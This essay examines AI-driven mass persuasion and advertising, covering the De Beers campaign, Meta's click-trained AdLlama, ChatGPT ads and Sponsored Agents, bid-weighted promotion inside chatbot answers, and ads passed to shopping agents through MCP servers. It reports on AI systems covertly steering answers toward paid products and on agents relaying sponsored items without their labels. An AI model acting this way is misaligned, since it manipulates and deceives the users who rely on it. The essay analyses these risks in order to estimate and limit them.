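# Mass persuasion and advertising by AI: how to estimate, detect and limit it

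## What mass persuasion means, and what advertising achieved before AI

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what a large number of people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Governments, political parties, churches and charities all practise it, and companies do so through advertising. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) puts the world's advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, roughly 0.75% of world GDP. AI systems now write some advertising and choose who receives it, and AI chatbots can try to persuade each customer in a separate conversation.

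Whether AI will persuade whole populations more effectively than older methods did depends partly on how well those methods worked. One campaign for diamond rings arguably changed how people in two countries get engaged, but most of the campaigns that researchers have measured carefully had almost no effect.

### Beliefs, wants and actions

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Any one of these can change without the others. A man's beliefs change if he comes to think that diamonds are rare. His wants change if he comes to feel that proposing without a diamond ring would be shabby, and this can happen without his learning anything new about diamonds. His actions change if he buys the ring. But he might want a ring he can't afford, or buy one he thinks is silly because his future in-laws expect it. So a survey that finds new beliefs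 is weak evidence about sales, and sales figures alone are weak evidence about wants.

Burtell and Woodside borrow a similar distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues. For Hovland, an opinion is the answer a person usually gives to a particular question, while an attitude is the inclination to approach or avoid something. Burtell and Woodside worry more about attitudes because attitudes are closer to what people do.

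Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they could accept. A jeweller gives a reason when he points out that a diamond will survive fifty years of daily wear. He manipulates when he promises a resale value that he knows the ring lacks, or plays on a nervous customer's fear of looking poor. Much advertising falls between the two. For example, a De Beers advertisement that ran in the United States in the 1980s, "How can you make two months' salary last forever?", contains no false statement but gives little reason to buy a diamond.

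Persuasion normally involves someone who intends to change minds, but Burtell and Woodside leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion, since a system can change minds in ways that nobody planned. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, which Google had not intended. Advertisers do intend to persuade, so a narrower definition that requires intent covers their campaigns, but the chatbots that carry those campaigns can also influence people in unplanned ways.

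### Some technical terms

A language model is an AI system that learns to produce text by predicting what comes next in an enormous body of writing. A chatbot is a language model that a company has set up to hold conversations. Most of this setup happens in post-training, which follows the prediction stage and shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding some answers over others. Developers can reward answers that people find helpful, and in principle they could also reward answers after which people buy something. The system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot's operator gives the model and the user normally does not see. A jeweller could use it to tell their shopping assistant to mention the larger stones first.

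In a randomised experiment, the researcher chooses at random who receives a message. Only chance determines who is in each group, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. Without random assignment, people who saw an advert may buy more only because the company targeted people who were going to buy anyway.

Researchers commonly report the size of an effect in percentage points or standard deviations. A change in percentage points is the difference between two percentages. If the share of brides with diamond rings goes from 5% to 27%, it has risen by 22 percentage points, although it has more than quintupled. An effect in standard deviations is the change in an attitude divided by how much that attitude varies between people. Suppose people rate their desire for a diamond ring from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation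 (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 25. A campaign that raises the average by 5 then has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

### The diamond campaign

De Beers, a company that British financiers set up in South Africa in 1888, controlled most of the world's diamond supply for much of the twentieth century. By the late 1930s it had far more diamonds than it could sell. According to *How Diamonds Became Forever* (Sullivan, 2013), one of its representatives wrote to the American advertising agency N. W. Ayer in 1938 to ask whether "the use of propaganda in various forms" might increase sales in the United States. Harry Oppenheimer, whose father ran the company, discussed the details with the agency's president in New York that September. *Have You Ever Tried to Sell a Diamond?*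 (Epstein, 1982) describes what happened next, largely from the agency's own memos.

De Beers had hardly any competitors, so Ayer could work on making Americans want diamonds in general rather than a particular brand. The agency set out to teach young men that a larger stone expressed a greater love, and to teach young women to regard the stone as part of any proper courtship. It bought colour pages in magazines and filled them with paintings by Picasso and Dalí. It put diamonds on film stars, and from 1946 it ran a weekly service that told 125 newspapers which stars were wearing them. It also sent lecturers into high schools. *The history of diamond engagement rings* (Blakemore, 2024) describes one of them, Gladys Babson Hannaford, the "Diamond Lady", who gave hundreds of talks a year and encouraged her female listeners to demand diamonds from their future fiancés. The agency also opened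 a "Diamond Information Center", which supplied journalists with history and news about the stones.

A girl in a school hall or a reader of the items about film stars had little reason to suspect advertising. That part of the campaign is closer to covert persuasion than to the magazine pages, which anyone could recognise as advertisements.

In 1947 Frances Gerety, a copywriter at the agency N. W. Ayer, wrote the line "A Diamond Is Forever" for De Beers. The slogan discouraged people from reselling their rings, which suited De Beers because it did not want old stones competing with new ones. In its strategy paper for that year, the agency named a target audience of some 70 million people aged 15 and over and aimed to make the ring "a psychological necessity".

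In 1941 Ayer told De Beers that American diamond sales had risen by 55% in three years, and by the end of the 1950s it reported that practically everyone in the new generation considered the ring necessary for an engagement. Ayer was describing its own success to a paying client, so the share of brides with diamonds would be better evidence, but sources disagree about the starting point. According to the BBC's *De Beers myth*, 10% of engagement rings contained diamonds on the eve of the Second World War and 80% did by the end of the century. Farmer, writing in the trade press, gives the same two percentages for first-time brides in 1940 and 1990. Quartz's *What the diamond industry is really selling* puts the share at the end of the 1930s at about a fifth of brides, and Brinig (1990), in *Rings and Promises*, cites a figure of 80% of brides as early as 1965. The share therefore rose by roughly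 60 or 70 percentage points, over a period that may have been as short as 25 years or as long as 50. Americans were already buying diamond engagement rings before this rise. By Epstein's account, three quarters of the diamonds De Beers sold in 1938 went into American engagement rings, though the rings were small and cheap.

Japan is a clearer example. The government did not allow diamond imports until 1959, parents commonly arranged their children's marriages, and rings were not part of courtship. De Beers hired another agency, J. Walter Thompson, which began its campaign in 1967. Its magazine advertisements presented diamonds as a sign of modern life, showing women with Western features and European clothes wearing them while cycling, sailing or climbing mountains. Just under 5% of engaged women received a diamond ring in 1967. Epstein puts the share at 27% in 1972, half in 1978 and about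 60% in 1981, a rise of about 55 percentage points in fourteen years.

### How much of the change was advertising?

The boldest claim about the United States is that De Beers's advertising campaign achieved less than the company thought. Brinig, a legal scholar, pointed out that diamond imports began to grow four years before the campaign, in 1935. That year, several large states abolished the breach-of-promise suit, which let a woman claim damages from a man who broke off their engagement. Women in this position had often slept with their fiancés, which at the time badly damaged their prospects of marrying anyone else. Brinig argued that once women could no longer sue, they needed some other security, and an expensive ring they could keep if the man left provided it.

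To test the idea, Brinig fitted equations to yearly American diamond imports from the 1930s to 1960. The share of the population living in states that had abolished the suit was the strongest predictor of how many diamonds were imported. The De Beers campaign made no statistically detectable difference to the quantity, though it was associated with higher prices.

This study is a good corrective, but its statistics are fragile. Nobody had kept records of ring sales, so Brinig used imports of gem diamonds instead, and the import figures were missing for four of the years. Brinig had no figures for De Beers' spending and could code advertising only as on or off, so the first year of the campaign counts the same as the twentieth. The equation for quantity leaves out income, although Americans were also recovering from the Depression in 1935. The finding on prices is weaker evidence against the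 advertising than it sounds, because Oppenheimer had originally wanted Ayer to get Americans to buy more expensive diamonds.

The bond theory also explains only why couples wanted a costly pledge, not why they chose diamonds, since gold or a savings account might have served. The need for a bond should also have faded as sex before marriage lost its stigma, yet Sullivan reports that 75% of American brides still wore a diamond engagement ring in 2013. That looks more like a self-sustaining custom.

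In *Why a Diamond Means Forever*, the historian Pequignot (2019), who used Ayer's records, attributes the agency's success to its skill in adapting the advertisements to changes in the economy, courtship and marriage. On this view, the agency influenced a trend that already existed.

In the 1960s De Beers agreed to market a large supply of very small Siberian stones for the Soviet Union, and it ordered Ayer to stop telling women that size mattered. The average diamond sold fell from one carat in 1939 to 0.28 carats in 1976, almost exactly the average size of the Siberian stones. By the late 1970s large stones were selling so slowly that the agency planned a campaign to undo the previous one. The supply of small stones would have lowered the average by itself, but Epstein also describes buyers coming to see large diamonds as ostentatious, which supply alone does not obviously explain.

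Nobody seems to have done an analysis like Brinig's for Japan. The country was quickly growing richer and adopting Western customs in those years, so some of the 55 points would probably have come without the advertising. But wealth cannot be the whole explanation, because De Beers failed to create the same custom in Germany, Austria, Italy and Brazil. Those failures also count against advertising as the whole explanation, since Germany and Brazil were, with Japan, the prime targets of the same international campaign, and J. Walter Thompson had strong offices in all three.

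So there is no defensible percentage for advertising's share of the credit. The evidence fits a campaign that achieved little except where people were already changing how they married. In those places, it seems to have mattered a great deal by establishing which object to buy and what price was proper.

### What ordinary campaigns achieve

The best large study of everyday advertising, *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021), found much less dramatic results. It estimated the effect of television advertising for 288 American consumer brands, all among the 500 best-selling in shops, using sales in 12,671 stores between 2010 and 2014.

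The three economists faced the usual difficulty that companies advertise when and where they expect to sell. They got around this by using the way American stations sell airtime. Advertisers buy most of it in bulk far in advance, then pick up leftover slots cheaply wherever they are available, so whether a city sees a few more advertisements in a given week is partly an accident. The economists compared each store's sales with its own sales at other times, adjusted for the season and the month, and measured how sales changed after these accidental differences in advertising. Without those adjustments, the typical effect was about twice as large, which suggests that about half of the apparent effect of advertising came from advertisers choosing good markets. A second method, which compared counties on either side of the border between two television markets, gave nearly the same result.

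Shapiro and colleagues expressed the result as an elasticity, which is the percentage by which immediate and later sales together rise when advertising rises by 1%. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. At the median, doubling a brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. For two thirds of the brands, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. The effect was clearly positive for 26% and, strangely, clearly negative for 7%.

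An imaginary brand at the median on every measure would have $341 million of yearly sales, $10.5 million of television advertising and an elasticity of 0.014. For this brand, 1% more advertising costs $105,000 and brings in about $48,000 of sales. If the manufacturer keeps 30 cents of each dollar as margin, it earns back roughly $14,000, a loss of 86%. Shapiro and colleagues calculated the return for each brand separately and found a median loss of 88% on a week's advertising at the same margin. For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar of television advertising lost money, and only a third did better with their whole schedule than they would have done with no television advertising.

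One reason so many firms wasted money on advertising may be that they believed the published research. Earlier reviews had put the average elasticity above 0.15, and at that figure the imaginary brand's extra $105,000 would have earned about $153,000. But those reviews drew on published estimates, and studies that find large effects are more likely to be published. An older set of randomised experiments avoided this problem. In the 1980s, researchers varied the commercials that different households received by cable and found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products, which is higher than the newer estimate but only about a third of what the reviews reported.

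Election campaigns do no better. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 40 field experiments on visits, calls, mailings and advertisements by American campaigns, and added nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people choose in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns persuaded voters only in two rare cases. In the first, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the candidate's opponents worked hard to identify persuadable voters. In the second, campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it later wore off.

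### How both can be true

Selection explains much of the gap. People retell the De Beers story because the campaign worked, whereas Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman chose brands from a list of bestsellers regardless of whether their advertising had succeeded. A fair sample of attempts to invent a national custom would presumably look just as disappointing. De Beers' own record offers some evidence of this, since the ring did not catch on in at least four countries.

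The main model of Shapiro and colleagues also assumes that an advertisement's influence shrinks by a tenth every week, so that half of it is gone in under seven weeks, and it ignores any influence after a year. Those assumptions are sensible for soft drinks, but Ayer advertised diamonds for over half a century, to people who had grown up with the earlier advertisements. A study that relies on chance variation in weekly advertising schedules would hardly detect an effect that builds over a generation.

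A social norm would not show up in the estimate either, because the allowance for the month removes anything that affects the whole country at once. Engagement rings are unusually likely to become a norm because everybody can see who has one, which is not true of a brand of washing powder. Each bride who wears a diamond makes the next bride's lack of one a little more noticeable. At some point couples buy the ring because other couples did, and the advertiser can take credit for those sales without paying for them.

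People's prior opinions may also matter. Shoppers have known the leading soft drinks since childhood, so they learn little from one more commercial. Shapiro and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for new products. Voters in a general election likewise already know which party they prefer. Japanese couples in 1967 had no opinion about diamond rings, but neither did many Germans, so the lack of a prior opinion is not enough for a campaign to succeed. De Beers also had almost no competition, whereas a candidate's advertisements compete with the other candidate's.

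### What AI could change

If settled opinions, short campaigns and loud opponents keep ordinary advertising weak, cheaper production will not by itself make it strong, but could lead to much more of it. If each unit of advertising cost about a seventh as much, the imaginary brand above would break even with no gain in persuasiveness. Cheap text does not save that much on television, where advertisers mainly pay for airtime, but it might in a channel where people are already paying attention, such as a chatbot.

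Conversation is the larger change. Hannaford could give only a few hundred talks a year, and everyone in the hall heard the same one. A language model can hold a separate conversation with each listener, ask what puts her off diamonds, and answer that objection. Burtell and Woodside expect that work such as door-to-door canvassing, which now takes many people, will no longer need most of them, and that reaching millions will take less time. They argued this in 2023 from the nature of the technology and did not measure it.

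Advertising through conversation can also adapt to the person. Wu and Bao (2025) observe in *Advertising in AI systems* that digital platforms became very good at choosing who sees an advertisement, while the advertisement stayed the same for everyone. A model can write a new one for each exchange, so regulators and rivals no longer have a fixed text to complain about.

The last feature is the channel. Ayer worked hard to spread its message through sources that did not look like salesmen, such as the lecturer, the newspaper columnist and the information centre. Many people now ask chatbots questions because they expect a straight answer, and some form a closer bond with them. Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, had reached 660 million users by 2020, and its sessions averaged 23 conversational turns, compared with nine in text chats between humans, according to an in-house study that Burtell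 and Woodside cite. They imagine a user who asks such a companion where to eat and is told about a restaurant that has paid for the mention. A man who asks his chatbot how to propose could likewise get an answer that an advertiser has paid for.

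## How AI advertising is made, targeted and delivered

To understand an advertising campaign, it helps to know who pays for it, who writes the message, what the writer is trying to maximise, where the message appears, and what the audience knows about its origin. In the De Beers campaign, the company paid and its agency wrote copy meant to sell more diamonds, and more expensive ones. The message reached people openly in magazines and less openly in school lectures.

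AI advertising can be harder to map. A language model may write the message, sometimes without the advertiser reading it. The model's training may have rewarded clicks, which are only loosely related to what the advertiser wants. Some ads go first to an AI agent, a system that does tasks such as shopping for someone, and reach a person only if the agent passes them on.

### How Meta trained a model to write ads

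Meta, the owner of Facebook, offers advertisers a tool called Text Generation. The advertiser types an ad, and a language model suggests other wordings. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore these, and can run up to five versions at once. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how they built AdLlama, an improved model for this tool, while working at Meta.

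Meta released the tool's first model in November 2023. It was a fairly small language model trained to imitate ads that a larger model had rewritten, following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". For a later version, Meta added examples written by human contractors. Both versions learned what a good ad sounds like, but their training included no data on which ads had worked.

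Facebook already had that information, because long before the tool existed, advertisers had been running several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same picture, title and target audience. Jiang and colleagues collected pairs of these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, as the better one. Since only the text differed, it is the most likely reason for the difference in clicks. The comparison is not quite an experiment, though, because Meta's delivery system, which does not assign ads at random, presumably determined who saw each version.

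They then used the pairs to train a reward model, a second AI system that reads a piece of ad text and gives it a score. The method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns two scores into a prediction of which text will win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two texts. Equal scores give each text a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the known winners as well as possible. Jiang and colleagues also tried a model that predicted the click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, and advertisers need that ranking to choose between wordings.

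The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The writing model produced new versions of ads, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the writing model to maximise the average of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) − α · length(y)

The advertiser's original text is x, the new version is y, and r(x, y) is the predicted reward, the reward model's estimate of how well the new version will do.

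The middle term penalizes drift from the original model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the word choices of the model in training (π) have moved from those of the model it started as (π_ref). It is zero when the two models behave identically. The reward model was trained only on real ads, so its scores may be badly wrong on strange text. Without the penalty, the writing model could learn to produce gibberish that happens to score well.

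The last term subtracts a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word), because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. The weights β and α set the size of the penalties for drift and length. Suppose a long, unusual ad has a predicted reward of 2.0 and loses 0.3 for drift and 0.4 for length, which leaves a score of 1.3. A shorter, plainer ad with a predicted reward of 1.7 that loses 0.1 for drift and 0.2 for length scores higher, at 1.4.

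The formula has no term for whether the ad is true or whether buyers are later glad they clicked. The drift penalty preserves some of the original model's behavior, and advertisers must select each version before it runs. Whether a misleading ad runs therefore depends largely on how carefully a busy advertiser reads five versions of the same sentence.

### The ten-week test

Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama on 34,849 American advertisers from February to April 2024. They randomly assigned each advertiser a tool that ran on either AdLlama or the better of the two imitation models. Over ten weeks the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was about 3.3% for advertisers with AdLlama and 3.1% for the others, a difference of two clicks per thousand views. This is a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance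 about 3% of the time if the models were equally good).

The estimate is imprecise, since its published standard error implies a 95% range from under 1% to about 13%. The estimate also compares one AI writer with another, so it doesn't show whether AdLlama outperforms a human copywriter.

Better wording may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, though no more ads, which gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from. But the gain was measured across all the new ads in the test that asked for an immediate response, including those whose advertisers ignored the AI's suggestions, so the effect on ads that AdLlama wrote could be larger.

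Clicks are also a weak proxy for sales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers mostly care about purchases, but these are so rare that they make a very noisy training signal. If 3% of viewers click and one clicker in fifty buys, 10,000 views bring 300 clicks and only six sales, and a rival text could get eight by luck. But the text that gets more clicks need not sell more. "You won't believe what this ring costs" would attract curious people who leave once they see the price. Putting the price in the headline would deter most of them and lose hardly any buyers.

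Clicks are even weaker evidence that an ad changed what people want. A woman who has been looking at rings all week may click on the better-worded ad because she already wanted a ring. Another person's idea of a proper engagement may shift over years of seeing such ads, even if they never click on one. The test left out brand advertising, which is meant only to be seen and which made up most of Ayer's work for De Beers.

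### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would put advertising into ChatGPT, and it began testing ads in the United States on 9 February. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) limits ads to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

ChatGPT's basic ad format is a small box below the answer, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. Several advertisers can share one box. OpenAI labels the box as sponsored and promises that ads don't influence the answer, though outsiders may not be able to verify this. Advertisers cannot see people's chats or personal details and receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

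An advertiser on ChatGPT describes the conversations where its product might be relevant, instead of buying particular search words. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT* calls these descriptions context hints. OpenAI's system compares the hints, the ad and the page it links to with the current conversation. If the user's settings allow, it also considers past chats and how the user has responded to earlier ads.

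An auction decides which ad appears. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, describe it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. In an example from The Keyword, which covers the advertising trade, a company will pay up to $5 for a click, but its nearest competitor bids $3.20, so it pays only slightly more than that.

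In the textbook version of such an auction, the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score, so the highest bid doesn't always win. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT how to propose. A florist bids $5 with a relevance of 0.2, for a score of 1.0, and a jeweller bids $3 with a relevance of 0.6, for a score of 1.8. The jeweller wins and pays about $1.67, the lowest bid that would have matched the florist's score. OpenAI's own weighting may well differ, but any weighting of this kind favours ads that fit the conversation.

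At first advertisers paid for views. In May OpenAI added payment by click, a website where any business could buy ads for itself, and tools that track whether people who click go on to buy (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Advertisers can now also ask the system to look for likely buyers, though they still pay per click in the version described in OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. By the end of August most campaigns bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. The system as a whole therefore optimises for something closer to sales than AdLlama's training did, although a recorded purchase may still come from someone who would have bought anyway.

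OpenAI does not show ads in ChatGPT to users it believes are under 18, or next to sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by Snyder of the NAI, an advertising-industry body, describes further exclusions in the company's policy in June, including political content, such as ads for candidates, and "emotionally reliant contexts", a phrase that Snyder thinks needs a clearer definition. Advertisers in finance, medicine and law need individual approval.

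Users get more information about some ads than others. In Snyder's screenshots from May, a Volkswagen ad and a Hilton ad both carry the sponsored label, but only the Volkswagen ad has a link to an explanation of how OpenAI personalises ads.

### How large it has become

ChatGPT ads had reached Britain, Japan, Brazil and two other countries by 11 August, and a week later OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced 31 more. By October, the ads were available in 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often ads appear. The marketing company Evertune's guide *How ChatGPT Ads Work* estimates that they appeared in about 12% of responses in June, but that figure comes from the company's own analysis.

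ChatGPT's advertising revenue has grown too. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI reported an annualised run rate of $1 billion at the end of August, meaning that a year at the recent pace would bring in $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives the latest figures from the company's chief financial officer, which were $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the higher rate may not last. Even $3 billion is under 1% of the $513 billion that forecasters had expected companies to spend on online advertising in 2025, a figure Jiang and colleagues cite. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so $2 billion a year is at most $2 per user, although many of them never see ads.

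It is less clear whether the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that several days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results. OpenAI cited as a success an online shop that got back three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. If that means three dollars of sales per dollar of advertising, as it normally would, a shop with a 30% margin would earn 90 cents and lose 10 cents per dollar of advertising, even if the ads caused all of those sales. A shop with higher margins or loyal new customers could still profit.

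### Sponsored Agents and automatic rewriting

In September and October OpenAI went beyond fixed ads. On 16 September it announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. When a user clicks on certain ads, ChatGPT offers a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. The user can explain what she is looking for, ask questions and follow a link to the advertiser's website. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that this conversation is labelled, "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers" and separate from the chat in which the ad appeared. The test is limited to selected advertisers in the United States.

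This is overt persuasion. The conversation is openly about a product, and the chatbot presumably takes the seller's side. A user who has just had neutral advice from ChatGPT may still transfer some of her trust to a sales chatbot in the same app, however it is labelled.

The October change is less visible to users. Southern (2026) confirmed in *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* that since 30 October OpenAI may alter ads automatically unless the advertiser opts out. According to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Ads Creative Enhancements Turn On October 30* (2026), which quotes the company's help page, the system can write new headlines and descriptions, translate them, resize pictures and send people to a different page of the advertiser's website. It works from the existing ad and website, and can adapt the wording to the conversation or the user's interests. In OpenAI's example,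 a user who has been discussing what to cook on a weeknight sees a headline about quick dinners instead of the grocery company's original, "Fresh groceries delivered".

The example is harmless and probably makes the ad more useful. But the system can write a new version during the conversation, and OpenAI does not let advertisers preview every one. Digital Matters points out that lawyers may have checked the original wording for a charity or health association, but they will never see the new text.

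Platforms gain from having many versions of an ad because, according to Digiday, more variants give the auction more signals and ultimately bring in more revenue. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training so that the model keeps learning from new clicks. This kind of training and automatic rewriting both already exist. If a platform combined them, a model could write an ad and adjust its style based on clicks without anyone at the advertiser reading the ad.

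### What other companies do

Most of OpenAI's competitors have made different choices. Qiu and Mei compared official documents as they stood in May 2026:

| Product | Paid advertising | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | Yes | Ads above, below and in some countries inside the summary |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Ads below the answer, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation |
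| Meta AI | None disclosed in the chat | Meta may use chats to choose ads on its other services |
| xAI's Grok | No official product found | None found |
| Perplexity | No | Users can buy products, but sellers cannot pay for a listing |
| Anthropic's Claude | No | A pledge to stay free of ads |

Google and Microsoft have mostly extended their existing advertising systems. Companies already running Google search or shopping campaigns are eligible for AI Overviews without making a new ad, and Google's automated systems handle the placement. Neither company offers separate bidding for its AI products, so advertisers can pay for ads that appear beside an AI's answer without having chosen to put them there. Microsoft's system analyzes the whole conversation in a session, not just the last question.

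Of the six policies, Meta's is the most interesting for anyone worried about persuasion, because the ad can appear somewhere other than the conversation that prompted it. A man who asks Meta AI how to propose may see no ads in the chat but later see ads for rings in his Instagram feed. Snyder distinguishes between matching an ad to the topic of a conversation, which is much like placing an ad beside a magazine article, and building a lasting profile from what someone wrote and using it elsewhere. Meta's policy allows chats to influence ads on its other services. OpenAI also uses past chats to choose ads, but users can turn this off.

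Perplexity, an AI search company, has stopped selling advertising. It now offers shopping, with product listings ranked by an algorithm. Anthropic has promised that users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that those answers will not include third-party product placements that users did not ask for. It publicized the pledge in February with a Super Bowl campaign attacking ads in chatbots. Anthropic could abandon this policy, though doing so after such a public campaign would be embarrassing.

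### Promotion inside the answer

All these systems either keep paid material separate from the answer or have no paid material. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product that auctions space inside the text a chatbot writes, but researchers have designed several ways to do so.

In one design, advertisers bid for influence over the words of an AI's answer. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one. Each advertiser has its own version of the model, which gives higher probabilities to words that suit the advertiser, and the system blends the versions according to the bids. Suppose an ordinary model would suggest a ring in 40% of answers about how to propose, and a jeweller's version would do so in 90%. In the simplest kind of blend, if the jeweller's bid buys a quarter of the weight, the chance becomes 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 90%, or 52.5%.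 The answer contains no separate ad, and any sentence in it might have appeared without the payment.

Other designs auction off one passage at a time, or have the model write a summary that divides the space among several sponsors. In experiments, people often failed to notice promotion in an answer. How strongly it changes what they buy is discussed later.

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the chance that the system recommends a product when someone has intervened to promote it, minus the chance when nobody has. If a chatbot recommends a jeweller in 10% of relevant conversations without the intervention and in 25% with it, the influence is 15 percentage points. The definition applies whether or not the answer looks like an ad, but measuring the influence requires a version of the system without the intervention, which usually only the platform has.

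The influence of AI advertising can be sorted into four levels, according to what changes. The most visible level is the mention of a particular product. Framing is less visible, such as an answer that makes diamonds in general sound like the natural choice. A system can also steer what the user does next, for example by choosing which website to open. The deepest level is a gradual change in what the user wants. A label can mark a product mention, but it is unclear where to put one in an answer that praises diamonds without naming a jeweller.

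This scheme organises the problem, but it is not evidence that the deeper kinds of influence are common. Qiu and Mei describe the research on these kinds as scattered demonstrations that they are possible.

A chatbot's answer may favour a product because an advertiser paid the platform or because the platform is promoting its own products. Outsiders can also steer an answer without the platform's help, for instance by rewriting their web pages so that chatbots are more likely to cite them. The user sees much the same answer in all three cases, but an advertising policy that covers only paid placements will miss the second and third.

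### Ads for AI agents

AI agents are increasingly the first readers of ads. An agent that shops or compares prices gets information from outside tools, many of them connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. The agent sends a request to an MCP server, which returns text that may include an ad. The agent's model then selects what to tell the user.

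Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues took a census of these servers in November (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). They gathered addresses from directories, software registries and other public records, and 101,363 servers responded and listed what they offered. The team sent queries to the tools that looked safe to call, searched the replies for signs of advertising, and had language models check the suspected cases. They found evidence of ads on 579 servers (0.57%), and on 226 of these the ads appeared in the tools' replies.

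Advertising to agents is still rare, at least by number of servers. The census could not measure how often people use each server, and one popular shopping tool could matter more than a thousand abandoned ones. It also missed servers that require a login.

Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents, but hardly any servers appeared to use them. On about half of the 226 servers, the operators had inserted the ads themselves. Most of these ads were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if someone buys. Such a link may well point to a product the tool would have listed anyway, so it doesn't prove that money changed the recommendation. Only nine servers carried items that the operator had clearly added as sponsored.

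The ads varied with the agent's query. When the researchers repeated a query, they got almost the same ads. When they kept the subject but added an intention to buy, the overlap between the two sets of ads fell by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether a tool labelled its ads did not depend on the query.

Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the team looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. Almost two thirds of the links concealed where they led, often behind a redirect on the operator's website.

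A label in the server's reply may not reach the user. Suppose a woman asks her agent to find a ring, and the tool returns ten rings, one marked as sponsored. If the agent recommends that ring and leaves out the word "sponsored", she can't tell that anyone paid, even though the seller followed the rules. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose that servers attach the label, the advertiser and the link's real destination to each ad as separate data, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model writes.

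## Measuring how far a conversation changes beliefs

Clicks are poor evidence that a message changed what people believe or want. Researchers therefore have to find out what people thought before and after the message, and estimate what they would have thought without it. Most of the careful work on chatbots concerns politics, where scholars had already run many such experiments on election campaigns, so the figures are mostly about policies and candidates rather than products.

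### The standard experiment

Participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, such as "The government should raise the minimum wage", on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person either to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group, which might watch an unrelated video. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. In the better experiments, they rate it a third time several weeks later.

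The control group is there because answers drift without any persuasion. People misread the question, or think about it properly only the second time. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 52 among people who talked to the chatbot and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The effect of the conversation is then 10 points, not 12. In practice researchers usually fit an equation:

after = a + b × treated + c × before

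Here "treated" is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot and 0 for the control group, so b is the effect. Adding the earlier rating makes the estimate more precise because it accounts for much of the variation between people.

An average effect of 10 points can mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a fifth of them moved by 50, so it does not show that 10% more people now agree. Some papers make this mistake more likely by calling points on the scale "percentage points". Others report the average size of the change regardless of its direction. By that measure, the 115 people who talked to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on manipulative conversations, shifted by 15.8 points on average. But if half of a group moves up by 15 points and the other half down by 15, the average shift is 15 and the net effect is zero.

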